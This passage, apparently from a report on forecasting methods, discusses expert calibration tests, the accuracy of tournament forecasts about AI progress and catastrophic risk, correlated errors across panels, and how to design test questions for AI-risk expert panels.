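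Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy was above the scrambled median in 42 studies and above the 95th percentile in 20, compared with the two or three expected by chance. They estimate that the random expert hypothesis may still be true in about a fifth of the studies.

*Is every expert equal?* (Harkema, 2022), a Delft bachelor's thesis that Cooke co-supervised, compared the best real expert in each of 50 panels with the best scrambled experts. The real expert scored above the scrambled median in 18 of 21 science studies, 11 of 15 health studies and 9 of 14 policy studies. Only the science result was statistically significant on its own, but the other two groups may have been too small. AI risk involves both science and policy, so it is unclear which result applies. Harkema also found that the best expert stood out more when the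 worst expert was very bad, so performance weights may work mostly by reducing the influence of poor performers.

The scrambling test is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty. But the test compares answers to similar questions within one study, so the advantage may not extend to other kinds of questions.

### What the tournament's first results show

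By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. These questions covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on them.

Overall accuracy gives little reason to prefer experts to superforecasters, or the reverse, because the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than their individual forecasts.

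Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Median forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change formula, but they did not beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple formulas.

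Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
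| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results are clearly not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and that one surprise affected all four. If we count it once, the odds are between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, which is fairly weak evidence. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1.

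Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had also expected faster progress than superforecasters in AI, but there their forecasts were closer to the truth. They may have understood AI better, or people may just tend to expect rapid progress in the field they work in.

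### When nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, included his own forecasts.

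| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
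| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers in 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd assessed the forecasts in October 2026, when a forecast for December could already be shown to be too low but not yet too high. The record may therefore look somewhat more one-sided than it will turn out to be. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue, for example, may prove too high. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. Still, many of the errors were far too big for the timing to explain.

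A few forecasters instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that its measurable parts were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace. With data up to July 2026, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

Comparing panels doesn't reveal a mistake that they all make (a common error, in the variance model). Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests how one can arise. In early 2025, it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes are natural, and several panels that made them could agree closely on a forecast that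 was much too low.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels in other fields, each with at least ten experts and ten test questions, and also found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel would do. Experts on the same panel tended to err in the same direction. The percentile at which the truth fell in one expert's distribution had an average correlation of 0.39 with the percentile in another's. If AI experts' errors were equally correlated, a panel of ten would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent experts, according to the formula for dependent experts.

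### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The tournament provides the most direct evidence on whether skill at forecasting near-term events extends to forecasting catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

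The study could have missed a weak relationship, because a score from 38 questions is partly luck. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With 150 people, the margin of error is about 0.16, so a study of that size could easily miss a correlation that small. A strong relationship would be harder to miss, but only if the questions measured the right skill, and many of the 38 had nothing to do with AI.

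Even a panel that predicts AI progress perfectly could be wrong about the danger. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely about the risk when both assumed the same date for artificial general intelligence. The risk also depends on whether advanced AI would have dangerous aims and whether people could control it, and benchmark scores are weak evidence about either.

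The format of the test questions is another obstacle. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that people who are good at one kind of estimate will be good at another. They cite two studies in which the experts who were better at estimating single quantities were worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The classical model's standard test uses quantities, while most AI-risk panels estimate the probability of an event. Cooke proposed a version for events, but it needs many more test questions, and analysts have rarely used it. Asking for a quantity such as the number of deaths from AI wouldn't solve the problem, because the test only checks how often the truth falls outside the 5th and 95th percentiles. A catastrophe with a 1% chance lies well beyond the 95th percentile, where the test can't distinguish a careful estimate from a careless one.

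Testing rare-event forecasts directly would take many questions. Suppose the tournament's two groups gave other, independent events the same probabilities they gave extinction from AI (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts), and none of those events happened. It would take 113 such events to produce odds of 20 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but for some, one answer would be much stronger evidence than the other. One such question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no, like a century without catastrophe, would be very weak evidence for the superforecasters' lower forecast.

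AI systems may offer another way to study transfer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how their performance declines on less traditional ones. Researchers could give one system thousands of questions about events after its training, ranging from routine to very unusual, and measure how fast its accuracy falls as the questions become more unusual. Few human panels would answer that many questions. The results would apply to that system, though, and human experts might lose accuracy at a different rate.

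### Test questions for an AI-risk panel

For an AI-risk panel that estimates quantities, the classical model is already practical. Hanea and Nane prefer test questions on the same subject as the real ones, with answers that nobody knows yet. Questions on a related subject with answers that already exist are their last resort, and they consider the two remaining combinations reasonable. A panel on ransomware, like SaferAI's, could use questions such as these:

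| | Same subject | Related subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer yet | The average ransom in an industry report due next month | The next major model's score on a set of security puzzles |
| The answer exists but is unpublished | The result of a finished uplift study | Last year's losses from another kind of online fraud, from confidential records |

SaferAI's pilot, the 2022 tournament and the 2026 Delphi study all combined answers using simple averages or medians. Analysts could now weight the tournament's forecasters by accuracy, because each forecaster's accuracy is known. Accuracy was unrelated to risk estimates, so mild weights would probably change the extinction estimates little. Weights concentrated on a few forecasters, as in the ice-sheet study, could change the estimates a lot, but the direction would depend on who happened to score best.

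For most AI-risk panels, test questions would therefore be more useful for diagnosing errors than for setting weights. If both panels answer the same 15 questions before any discussion, the organiser can see whether one panel gives ranges that are too narrow, or whether both keep erring in the same direction. If both err in the same direction, their agreement on the main question is no reason for confidence. The organiser could show the experts their results before they estimate the real risk, so they can try to correct the error. The test answers would have to be known by then, which rules out forecasts that take months to resolve.
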